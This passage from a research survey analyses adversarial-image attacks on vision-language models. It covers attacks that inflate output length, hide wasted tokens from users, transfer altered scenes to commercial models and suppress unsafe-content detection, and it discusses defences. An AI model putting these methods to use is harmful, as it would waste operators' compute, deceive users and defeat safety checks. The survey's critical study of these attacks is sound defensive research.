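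The researchers tested four models from 2022 and 2023 on 1,000 photographs from each of MS-COCO and ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8 and a limit of 512 tokens. On MS-COCO, BLIP's captions grew from 10 tokens to 319 on average, and InstructBLIP's from 64 to 140. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. On BLIP-2, the term that attacks the end token produced 119 tokens alone, the term that makes the model unsure of its next word produced 140 alone, and all three terms together produced 227.

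Much of the extra text was false. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4.

### Trapping the model in a loop

*LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead made the text more repetitive. The researchers first had each model caption 10,000 images and recorded the average probability that it would produce the end token after each kind of word or punctuation. The models were much more likely to stop after punctuation than after adjectives. The attack's loss multiplies each end-token probability by a weight based on these averages, so the attack concentrates on the places where the model would normally stop.

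A second term shrinks the hidden states to try to make the output loop, because the researchers had noticed that looping outputs go together with small hidden states that vary little. In one example, given a photograph of a train, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lists yellow and black striped vehicles, then repeats "a yellow and black striped plane" over and over.

The ablation tests suggest that neither idea accounts for most of the attack's success. On 100 MS-COCO images, lowering the end-token probability with equal weight at every position made Qwen2.5-VL-3B write 844 tokens on average. Weighting by the kind of word raised this to 927, and adding the repetition term raised it to 964. Adding momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, brought every output to the limit of 1,024. The full Verbose Images attack reached only 328. Its uncertainty and diversity terms may compete with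 the end-token term for the same pixels, much as the rationale term did in the attacks on chain of thought. The two implementations could also differ in other ways.

The images also lengthened answers to questions the attacker had not planned for. When the researchers asked which ocean is the largest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B produced 18 tokens with a clean image and 158 with an attacked one. In the example they show, it correctly named the Pacific, then went on to discuss at length the ocean's depth, its wildlife and the definition of "largest". Reworded questions about the image itself produced 550 to 611 tokens, compared with 71 to 129 on clean images.

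### Hiding the extra tokens from the user

*Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image that makes a model give a normal answer followed by a long run of special tokens. Models use these tokens for formatting, for example to mark the start of a turn in a conversation. Chat software usually removes them before showing the text, so the user sees an ordinary answer that took a long time to arrive. This makes the attack harder to notice than one that produces a page of irrelevant text.

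The loss has three parts. The first keeps the beginning of the output close to the model's answer to the clean image. The second raises the probability of the chosen special token at each of the 1,024 positions after that answer, and the third lowers the score of the end token throughout. To make the image work with unknown questions, the attack picks one of 40 prepared questions at random at each of its 5,000 steps.

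The researchers then tested 10 MS-COCO images with 20 new questions each, under a limit of 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output grew from 80 to 1,543 tokens, and its response time from 2.7 to 49.4 seconds. The visible part of its answers grew from 79 to 160 tokens, but GPT-4.1-mini rated them about the same as before (4.75 out of 5, against 4.72). Gemma 3's output grew from 212 to 1,495 tokens and its score fell from 4.09 to 3.68, so the disguise worked less well on that model.

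This result needed a large perturbation budget of 64 out of 255. The perturbation was applied after the model's preprocessing had rescaled the image's values, so the budget can't be compared directly with one in pixels. At 8 out of 255 on the same scale, Qwen2.5-VL-7B never reached the output limit and wrote only 164 tokens on average. The researchers say the changes are inconspicuous even at 64, but they show example images rather than a test with human viewers.

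Hidden Tail also best fits the case of an honest user, because its attacker posts images online that other people or search tools later feed to a model. Fu and colleagues mainly imagine an attacker who submits the images personally to a free web service. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* that an attacker who submits images personally to a service that charges by use may mostly run up their own bill. Their own attack also alters the text prompt, so it falls outside the threat model here.

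### Optimizing for the actual length

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* that losses like the one in Verbose Images use probabilities from a single pass through the model. If the attack makes the model continue past token 20, where it used to stop, the model writes new words that the loss has never scored, and it may stop at token 30. The attacker would like to maximize length directly, but length is a whole number that results from picking tokens one at a time, so it has no gradient with respect to the pixels.

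Their verbose-text induction attack has two stages. In the first, they put text where the image vectors normally go and search for text that makes the target write as much as possible. They use reinforcement learning to train a small language model, GPT-2 XL, to propose this text, with the number of tokens the target writes as the reward. In the second stage, they alter the image until the vectors from the encoder and projector point in nearly the same direction as the vectors of that text. Each step of this stage takes less compute because it doesn't run the target's language model.

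The researchers tested 100 MS-COCO images with a budget of 8 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL reached the limit on every image, and InstructBLIP on nearly all of them. On the same models, Verbose Images pushed Qwen2-VL past 1,000 tokens for 70% of images and LLaVA for 42%, which supports the researchers' complaint that the older attack is unreliable. They did not compare their method with LingoLoop, which has the model write a new output at every step and so keeps scoring the longer text as it appears. They also did not report energy use or response times for the attacked images.

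### Why the multipliers are hard to compare

The papers' headline results are multiples of the clean length, ranging from about 2 to more than 350. The table gives averages on MS-COCO for the models that were not trained to reason. A dash means the study did not measure the quantity.

| Attack | Model | Token limit | Clean tokens | Attacked tokens | Length | Response time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
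| Verbose Images | BLIP | 512 | 10 | 319 | 32× | 24× | 43× |
| Verbose Images | BLIP-2 | 512 | 9 | 227 | 26× | 20× | 20× |
| Verbose Images | InstructBLIP | 512 | 64 | 140 | 2.2× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| Verbose Images | MiniGPT-4 | 512 | 45 | 321 | 7.1× | 6.5× | 6.4× |
| LingoLoop | InstructBLIP | 1,024 | 86 | 1,002 | 12× | 12× | 7.4× |
| LingoLoop | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1,024 | 67 | 1,020 | 15× | 15× | 16× |
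| LingoLoop | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,024 | 89 | 798 | 9.0× | 8.3× | 8.6× |
| LingoLoop | InternVL3-8B | 1,024 | 76 | 554 | 7.3× | 7.0× | 7.3× |
| Hidden Tail | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,048 | 80 | 1,543 | 19× | 18× | – |
| Hidden Tail | Gemma3-4B | 2,048 | 212 | 1,495 | 7.1× | 7.0× | – |
| Verbose-text induction | BLIP-2 | 1,024 | 8 | 1,024 | 122× | – | – |
| Verbose-text induction | InstructBLIP | 1,024 | 12 | 1,014 | 87× | – | – |
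| Verbose-text induction | LLaVA-1.5 | 1,024 | 108 | 1,024 | 9.4× | – | – |
| Verbose-text induction | Qwen2-VL | 1,024 | 158 | 1,024 | 6.5× | – | – |

An attack can't multiply a model's output length by more than the token limit divided by the output length for the unmodified image. Verbose-text induction drove both BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL to the limit every time, but the multiplier was 122 for BLIP-2 and 6.5 for Qwen2-VL because BLIP-2 normally writes very short captions.

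Raising the limit also inflates the multiplier. LingoLoop's multiplier on Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 3.8 with a limit of 256 tokens and 30 with a limit of 2,048. Fu and colleagues then ran the images made under the 2,048 limit, unchanged, with a limit of about 32,000. The average output rose to 23,845 tokens, or 352 times the clean length.

A length multiplier means little without details of the test. For Verbose Images on InstructBLIP, the original study reports 2.2×, the LingoLoop study's rerun gives 3.9× and the rerun by Luo and colleagues gives 86×. The three tests differed in token limit and number of optimization steps, and their clean captions averaged 64, 86 and 12 tokens, respectively. The multiplier also depends on the method of averaging. The original paper's headline figure of 7.87× for MS-COCO divides the average attacked length across all four models by the average clean length. Averaging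 the four models' own multipliers would give almost 17×.

The share of outputs that reach the token limit is more informative, especially when measured at several limits. Hidden Tail took Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the limit in 72% of tests at 2,048 tokens but in only 52% at 4,096. The paper concludes that the model is in a loop that only the limit can end, but at least some of the outputs that reached 2,048 tokens evidently ended on their own before 4,096.

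### Long output and long reasoning

Almost all of these tests asked the model to describe a photograph. A model that responds with a long list of striped planes isn't reasoning about anything. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates "overthinking", in which the model stays on the task and ends normally but writes more than is useful, from "unbounded drift", in which it loses the task or the ability to stop. The survey classes LingoLoop as drift and Hidden Tail as overthinking. By the survey's own definition, Hidden Tail fits drift better, because a run of formatting tokens has nothing to do with the question.

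Hidden Tail includes one reasoning model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL. The model's total output grew from 324 to 1,831 tokens (5.7×), and its response time rose from 12.9 to 73.2 seconds. It reached the 2,048-token limit in 84% of tests. But its visible text grew only from 323 to 468 tokens. About nine-tenths of the increase consisted of special tokens, so the images did little to make the model think for longer.

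In a comparison run in the same study, the researchers used Verbose Images on MiMo-VL, and the visible text rose from 323 to 1,220 tokens while the quality score fell from 4.67 to 2.34. The researchers do not report how much of that text was thinking and how much was answer. The split matters to the user because an output that hits the length limit during thinking contains no answer.

Attacks that deliberately prolong reasoning have mostly used text. *CODE* (2026), a paper on text-based reasoning models, describes inputs that trigger needless rounds of checking even for simple questions. Zhu and colleagues also describe attacks on reasoning length as working through prompts, and they regard research on attacking multimodal reasoning models as still at an early stage. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one image-based attack in its related work. That attack uses readable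 text in the scene to make robot models reason excessively, so it isn't an adversarial image in the sense used here. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies how overlong reasoning can spoil a correct answer even without an attacker.

### Limits and repetition checks

A token limit is the simplest defence, and it always bounds the damage. With a limit of 256 tokens, LingoLoop still made Qwen2.5-VL-3B use 4.4 times its normal energy. That limit would rarely cut off captions from a model that averages 68 tokens, but it would cut off many of MiMo-VL's normal outputs, which average 324. Even with a limit of 2,048, 3% of MiMo-VL's outputs on clean images reached the limit. Operators of reasoning models therefore have to allow long outputs, and an attacker can use up the whole allowance.

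Operators can also discourage repetition while the model writes. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A stricter setting prevents the model from writing any pair of tokens twice. Fu and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table gives average output lengths in tokens.

| Setting | Clean images | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
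|---|---|---|---|
| Default penalty (1.05) | 68 | 328 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.10 | 66 | 265 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.15 | 81 | 445 | 1,024 |
| Default penalty, no repeated pairs | 207 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

None of the defence settings shortened LingoLoop's outputs. Forbidding repeated pairs tripled the length of ordinary captions and nearly tripled their energy use, probably because the model had to keep rewording common phrases. The ban also made the Verbose Images attack far more effective.

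Checking the text for repetition afterwards worked better. A filter that looked for any three-word sequence occurring more than five times caught 68% of 50 looping outputs, but only 36% when it looked for seven-word sequences. The study gives no false-alarm rate, and legitimate tables, program code and long lists also repeat phrases. Checking finished text is also too late to save computation. An operator could run the filter during generation, but a false alarm would then cut off a good answer.

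Fu and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by monitoring for unusually small hidden states. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 4% of clean images, the monitor detected 38% of attacks. Raising the detection rate to 88% meant flagging 58% of clean images. Two guard models built to detect harmful content classified all 50 attacked outputs they were given as safe, which is unsurprising because the text was about harmless subjects like bread and trains.

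The Hidden Tail study tested no defences. The output its attack produces may be easier to detect than a loop of ordinary words, because a server can count special tokens before removing them, and a normal answer should not contain hundreds in a row. Stopping generation at that point would not affect what the user sees, because the visible answer is already complete.

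## Attacks on models whose internals are hidden

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret for their main models. Transfer attacks avoid this requirement by computing the image on open models, called surrogates. They now often succeed on commercial models when the goal is to change what a picture seems to show. Choosing the exact words of the output, including any reasoning, is much harder.

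### One image against several encoders

An image optimized on a single surrogate tends to exploit quirks of that network. Attackers therefore optimize one image against several surrogates, which favours changes that work on all of them. They often use vision encoders without a language model attached. A common choice is CLIP, a family of open encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

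The attacker picks a target picture, such as sheep in a field, and alters a source picture, such as a motorboat, until the encoders give both nearly the same vector. With M encoders f₁ to f_M and a change δ to the source image x, the basic objective is

$$\max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{target})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

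An average score can hide a failure on one encoder. An image that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all three, but it has hardly affected the third encoder, which the closed model may resemble. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores, which is 0.08 for the first image and zero for the second. Their method, O-Attack, also compares vectors from several late layers of each encoder, whereas earlier attacks used only the last layer. They measured how similarly different networks represent the same pictures and found some of the closest matches between a surrogate and a target model just before the final layer.

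Researchers could measure shared features only in open models. Nobody outside the companies knows what encoders GPT or Claude use, so the evidence that these models share features with the surrogates is that the attacks work. Attacks work better with more surrogates. Across six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded in 81.4% of cases with three versions of CLIP, and in 60.0% to 74.9% with one or two.

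### What transfers to commercial models

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues had the target model describe both the altered image and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the rating instructions, a score just above 0.5 means the descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. The table gives success rates in per cent for different perturbation budgets out of 255.

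| Model | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.0 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Average of six models | 47.7 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

The rates fall as the required similarity rises, and for many models they approach zero at the strictest settings. The motorboat example shows why. GPT-5.4 described three sheep peeking out of a trailer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Both models reported the attacker's sheep, but neither described the field in the target picture, and Claude still mentioned the boat.

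*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method, M-Attack, and its subtitle reports over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. When Nie and colleagues reran M-Attack with a budget of 16, it succeeded in only 29.1% of cases on GPT-5.4. Newer models may be harder to attack this way, but the studies may also have used different images or thresholds, so the drop doesn't measure progress in robustness.

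When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models ordinary questions about the source pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on attacked ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 21.9%. The attacker did not need to know the questions, because the attack replaced the scene that the models recognized, which changed most of their answers.

Attackers can also use a model's replies to decide where to alter an image. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of the image, ask a model about what remains, and record how much its answers change. They then allocate more of the perturbation budget to the regions that affect the answers most, but still compute the perturbation on open surrogate models. An attacker who puts these preliminary questions to an open model doesn't have to contact the closed target before the attack.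 This version reached success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with up to 97% when the target itself answered the questions. Both figures are best results, so they overstate what an attacker could typically expect.

### Why a scene transfers more easily than a sentence

Different encoders must all represent a sheep so that a language model can tell it from a boat. An attack that moves the vectors towards "sheep" can exploit what the encoders' representations have in common. Whether a model outputs an exact sentence also depends on the language model behind the encoder, its vocabulary of tokens and the wording of the question, and an attacker who computes the image on other models can't adjust it to any of these.

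Errors also accumulate over a long text. Suppose an image makes a surrogate write each of 60 chosen tokens with probability 0.999, provided that the earlier ones are correct. The surrogate then writes the whole text with probability 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. If the probability per token falls to 0.95 on the closed model, that model writes the whole text only about 5% of the time. Making a model describe sheep is much easier, because thousands of different sentences would meet that goal.

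Attacks that target a single object partly transfer to models whose internals are hidden. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes attacks that target one object while preserving the rest of the scene. On GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, with a perturbation budget of 16, success rates for its two methods were about 20% and 30% lower than in tests where the attacker knew part of the target model.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* shows how much less effective an attack can be when the attacker optimizes on only one model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models that rate how well a generated picture matches its description. They optimized each image to make the model answer "Yes" to simple questions about the image's content, rather than produce a long exact text. They also optimized it to move the model's internal vectors closer to those of highly rated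 pictures.

With a budget of 8, the images raised the ratings given by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were computed on, by 11 to 13 points out of 100 under three prompts that asked for a numerical rating. The gain was 3.6 to 6.1 points on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 0.02 to 0.70 points on GPT-5. The GPT-5 results are weak evidence of a real effect, because random noise alone changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ratings by up to 0.8 points under the same prompts. The paper nonetheless calls the transfer robust. The study did not vary how much the models reasoned.

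### Making the model unsure of its next word

A different approach is to make the model uncertain, without choosing a new scene for it to see. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, do this by raising the entropy of the model's next token, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, "dog" and "cat". If it gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.06. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.33, and at 0.5 each it reaches its maximum of 0.69. Hoscilowicz and Janicki calculated entropy over the 50 most likely tokens, for which the maximum is ln 50, or about 3.91.

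One attack uses projected gradient descent to raise the average entropy across a small set of open models. The loss covers only the first token of the answer, but the attack can also cause errors in later words.

The test picture was a screenshot of a web page. The researchers measured the effect by dividing the entropy on the attacked image by the entropy on the clean image or on an image with random noise of the same size, whichever was higher. A ratio of 1 means the attack did no better than the stronger control. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3-VL-2B, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. In the transfer tests, they computed the attacked image on two models from one family and tried it on a model from the other. The table shows the best setting for each test.

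| Test | Budget | Qwen3-VL-2B | Mean of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, whole image | Unlimited | 6.84 | 5.08 |
| White-box, whole image | About 2.6/255 | 3.15 | 2.30 |
| Transfer, whole image | Unlimited | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| Transfer, whole image | About 2.6/255 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| White-box, patch covering 9% of the page | Unlimited | 3.41 | 3.05 |

When the attacker had full access to the model's internals, even an invisible change to the image more than doubled the entropy, but almost none of that effect carried over to an unseen model. The attack transferred noticeably only with an unlimited budget, which allows any pixel to take any value.

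Hoscilowicz and Janicki then asked commercial models to describe the images. At the small budget, every model described the web page correctly. At the unlimited budget, GPT-5.1 described a dramatic moment in a football match, o3 described an educational display about a "cell factory", and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting described suburban houses. Gemini 3.0 called the picture corrupted static or noise, and Grok 4 refused to help with what it called a jailbreak image.

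These examples show that some commercial models invent a scene when given a meaningless picture, but they don't show that the entropy attack was the cause. The paper reports the clean and random-noise controls only for the open models, so GPT-5.1 might have described a football match in random static too. When the attack can change an image without limit, the result may no longer look like the original, which would put it outside the usual definition of an adversarial image. Gemini's answer was probably correct.

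In the white-box tests, some models output repetitive text or a statement that they couldn't see an image, while the commercial models mostly wrote fluent descriptions of things that weren't there or switched to another language. A fluent false description is harder for a user to notice than these other failures.

### Disruption and injection

An attack's success rate can measure how often the output changed or how often it contained what the attacker chose. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured these separately and found that the output changed about 90 times as often as it contained the attacker's chosen content.

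They chose seven target phrases, including a web address and "tell me your card number". For each phrase and each of three sets of surrogate models, they computed an image meant to make the models write the phrase whatever the user asked. A separate network then converted this image into faint noise with a perturbation budget of 16, and they added the noise to ordinary photographs and screenshots. They compared answers to harmless questions about the clean and attacked versions of each picture, for a total of 6,615 pairs.

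| What happened | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the answer substantially or completely different | 46.6% |
| Anything related to the target phrase appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The target phrase appeared word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The 66.4% average combines BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answers, with three other models that changed about 99.5% of theirs. The measure is also generous because it counts rewording as a change. On Qwen2-VL-2B, every answer changed by this measure, but the language model judged only 56.2% to be substantially different. Because the comparison is with clean images, it doesn't show how many answers random noise would have changed.

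The two exact hits came from a screenshot of program code. When asked to extract all the text, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a web browser and wrote the attacker's address. On a scanned shipping bill, the card-number phrase made DeepSeek-VL-1.3B invent an account number and bank details, which matched the phrase's general topic but not its wording. Partial successes like this were more common on documents and code, where an address or account number could plausibly appear.

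The low injection rate applies to this particular two-stage attack. Liu and Lao tested it on the same models they had used as surrogates, so poor transfer alone does not explain the failure. They attribute it partly to the second stage, which loses specific words when it converts the first image into noise. With full access to a model, the Manipulation Attack produced its chosen texts in most cases. Liu and Lao also tried one of their successful images on GPT-4o, which detected distortions, read the code correctly and did not write the address. They made only this one attempt and kept no transcript.

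Distinguishing disruption from injection also clarifies the results on commercial models. The Confusion Attack is designed only for disruption, and the drop in question-answering accuracy under O-Attack also measures disruption. O-Attack's similarity score measures a form of injection, because the target's subject has to appear in the description, though no particular words are required.

### Transfer attacks and reasoning effort

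Comparing success rates between a reasoning model and an ordinary one does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their encoders and training. A fairer test varies the amount of reasoning within one model. Nie and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using five settings from no reasoning to extra-high effort.

More reasoning did not reliably protect either model. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% at high effort. In one example, an altered image fooled the model only when it reasoned before answering. The paper concludes that reasoning can strengthen the attack, but it doesn't give the number of images in this test. With 100 images, each rate would have a standard error of almost five percentage points, and chance could explain the difference. The result is better evidence that reasoning doesn't greatly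 reduce the attack's success than that reasoning increases it.

Reasoning also had little chance to help with this task, because describing a picture depends mainly on recognizing what is in it. Re-examining the picture doesn't help much if the model uses the same altered vectors. Questions with several steps might give the model more chances to detect a contradiction, but this test did not include any.

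A model's reasoning can still go wrong when the attacker doesn't write the reasoning text. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude's from 65.7% to 1.0%. In the published examples, the models justified their wrong answers by describing harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall. The attack had changed what the models saw, and their explanations matched the false scene, much as the model's did in the 2024 study with the bison.

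None of the studies described here made a commercial model write a chain of thought chosen by the attacker, or showed an adversarial image making one skip or prolong its reasoning. ReasonBreak, which targeted models such as o3 and GPT-5, comes closest to the first, but it aims to spoil an inference, not dictate its steps. The transfer studies score descriptions, answers and ratings, so they can't show how often the reasoning changed. None of them attacked the newest systems, such as GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Zhang tested only with unattacked images.

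## Models that reason with cropped images or hidden vectors

The models described so far reason in text, if at all. Two newer designs use other kinds of steps before answering. A Visual CoT model picks a region of the image, crops it and processes the crop. A latent reasoning model computes a series of hidden vectors that it never turns into words.

### Where the perturbation enters

A typical Visual CoT model works in three steps. It reads the whole image x and the question q and predicts a box b around the most relevant region. It then cuts out that region as a crop c, and answers from the whole image, the crop and the question together:

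$$b = \mathrm{box}(x, q), \qquad c = \mathrm{crop}(x, b), \qquad a = \mathrm{answer}(x, c, q)$$

An altered image affects all three steps. Suppose a user asks for the total on a scanned receipt, and the perturbation moves the box up one line, to the subtotal. The model may then read the crop correctly and still give the wrong amount. Even if the box is in the right place, the crop contains altered pixels, and the full altered image is still in the context when the model answers.

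The second look could also help the model, because the perturbation may have less effect on the crop than on the whole image. The attacker tuned the perturbation to the image at its original size, and cropping and enlarging part of the image changes how the altered pixels line up with the encoder's patches.

An attacker can also target the coordinates directly. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict where to click on a screen, including perturbations that move the click outside the correct region or into a region the attacker chose.

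Latent reasoning has no box or crop. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, describe the usual procedure. The model outputs a special token that starts latent mode. From then on, it feeds the last hidden state of its final layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. After a number of steps, usually fixed in advance, it returns to writing text. Each hidden vector depends on the image, the question and the earlier vectors:

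$$h_i = f(x, q, h_1, \dots, h_{i-1})$$

A small change might spread more easily through a chain of hidden vectors than through text. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "bicycle" from 0.9 to 0.7, a model that always picks the most likely word still writes "bicycle", and the next step receives the same word as before. A hidden vector is not rounded to a single word, so the next step receives the full change. Whether this matters depends on how much the answer relies on the vectors.

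### Visual CoT under corruption and attack

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Visual CoT with direct answering by running two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, with and without the cropping step. The questions came from four datasets: CUB (photographs of birds), SROIE (scanned receipts), DocVQA (documents) and TextCaps (photographs that contain text). GPT-4o judged whether the answers were right.

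The researchers used eight ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and low contrast, and four gradient attacks. They tested these twelve perturbations on two models and four datasets, for 96 settings in total. The attacks targeted only the vision encoder, not the box or the answer. They altered the image to move the encoder's output for the whole image as far as possible from its output for the clean image. At the strongest level, three of the attacks had a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, while the fourth penalized large changes instead of forbidding them.

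The study's main measure is the performance drop rate, the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses:

$$\mathrm{PDR} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{clean} - \mathrm{Acc}_{perturbed}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{clean}}$$

On CUB, PGD reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with Visual CoT from 76% to 74%, a drop rate of 2/76, or 2.6%. Without Visual CoT, accuracy fell from 58% to 54%, a drop rate of 6.9%. A negative drop rate means the model did better on the perturbed images.

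Visual CoT was more robust in this example, but across all 96 settings Xu and colleagues report a higher average drop rate with it (26.3%) than without it (18.6%). The drop was larger with Visual CoT in 70 of the settings, though Visual CoT was still more accurate on perturbed images in 79.

Both results can be true because Visual CoT starts from a higher accuracy. On TextCaps, one of the attacks cut VisCoT's accuracy from 68% to 41% with cropping (a relative drop of 39.7%) and from 56% to 37% without it (33.9%). With cropping, the model lost a larger share of its correct answers but was still more accurate after the attack.

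Whether Visual CoT is more fragile depends on the measure. For choosing between the two methods for use on attacked images, the relevant measure is the remaining accuracy, which favours Visual CoT. The drop rate indicates how far a score measured on clean images can be trusted.

### The four gradient attacks alone

The table below covers only the gradient attacks, because blur and low contrast, which make up two-thirds of the settings, are not adversarial. The drop rates are recomputed from the accuracies that Xu and colleagues published. FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and PGD also adds a random starting point. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the only one without a fixed budget.

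| Attack | Average drop, direct answer | Average drop, Visual CoT | Settings where Visual CoT dropped more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.2% | 41.1% | 5 of 8 |
| BIM | 35.7% | 42.9% | 6 of 8 |
| PGD | 43.4% | 41.2% | 4 of 8 |
| C&W | 32.2% | 48.0% | 6 of 8 |
| All four | 35.6% | 43.3% | 21 of 32 |

Accuracy dropped more on average with Visual CoT than with direct answering, except under PGD and on the receipts. On the receipts, the average drop was 70.6% with Visual CoT and 74.5% without it. Visual CoT was more accurate than direct answering in 25 of the 32 settings and tied in three, but its average lead shrank from 15.7 percentage points on clean images to 5.1 points on attacked ones. This may be because the extra answers Visual CoT gets right depend on fine detail, which a perturbation easily spoils.

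These figures are imprecise. Every CUB score is an even number, which suggests a sample of about 50 questions. If so, the fall from 76% to 74% is a difference of one question, and a score of 76% has a standard error of about six points. On the receipts, LLaVA-1.5 answered 9% of the questions correctly without Visual CoT, so a one-point change in its accuracy under attack changes its drop rate by 11 points. On CUB, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy when answering directly rose from 58% to 64% or 66% under three of the four attacks.

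The published tables also disagree with each other. The drop-rate table lists those three improvements as losses. Calculated from the accuracies, the drop is larger for Visual CoT in 64 of the 96 settings, not 70. For VisCoT on CUB under PGD, the main results give 74% accuracy with cropping, but an appendix gives 46% for what appears to be the same test. With the appendix figure, Visual CoT's average drop under PGD would be 45.8%, and the exception in the table would disappear.

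As the paper describes them, FGSM, BIM and C&W all start from the clean image and measure how far the encoder's output has moved from its clean value. That distance starts at zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction to move in. Either the actual code must have differed from the description, or rounding errors must have supplied the first step. PGD avoids this problem by starting from random noise, but the evidence of extra fragility is weakest for PGD.

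### Wrong boxes and extra crops

Xu and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the crop. To test this, they compared the predicted boxes with the correct ones using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the score is one-third. The more a perturbation lowered this score, the more accuracy tended to fall.

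That would be expected if errors in the box carry forward to the answer. But a perturbation that badly damages an image could also spoil the box and the answer independently. Forcing the model to use the correct box on an attacked image would distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers also perturbed the crop as well as the whole image. This lowered accuracy in all 64 settings with ordinary corruptions, but in only 18 of 32 with gradient attacks. Accuracy rose in the other 14. For example, VisCoT's accuracy on receipts under BIM rose from 6.0% to 16.5%. The crop clearly matters when the image is blurred or noisy, but these results don't establish that it is the weak point under a gradient attack.

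Their remedy, which requires no retraining, is to give the model more crops. They added Grounding DINO, a separate network that finds the regions of an image matching a piece of text. The system keeps every region that this detector scores above a confidence threshold, typically 0.4, and passes the crops to the model along with the original inputs. If the model's own box is wrong, one of the others may still contain the answer.

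Accuracy on perturbed images rose by 6% on average. The gains were largest on DocVQA, where they often exceeded 10% under pixelation, warping and contrast changes. More crops might also raise accuracy on clean images, in which case the drop rate could stay the same. The attacks were computed on the model's own encoder, without accounting for the detector, Grounding DINO. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both networks with one image, so the gain may not hold under an attack designed for the combined system.

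### What newer models do with a wrong crop

VisCoT always crops once. Newer models decide whether to zoom and can do so several times, which should give them a chance to notice a bad crop and try again. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers replaced the model's first crop with a random part of the image that did not contain the object in question, then checked what the model wrote next. The test involved no adversarial attack.

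When the crop did not contain the object, DeepEyes still reported it as present in 98.8% of cases, PixelReasoner in 56.9% and CodeV in only 0.7%. But CodeV also reported the object as absent in 87.9% of crops that did contain it. CodeV often zooms again after a bad crop, but it usually does so after a good one too, so zooming again is not evidence that it has checked the picture.

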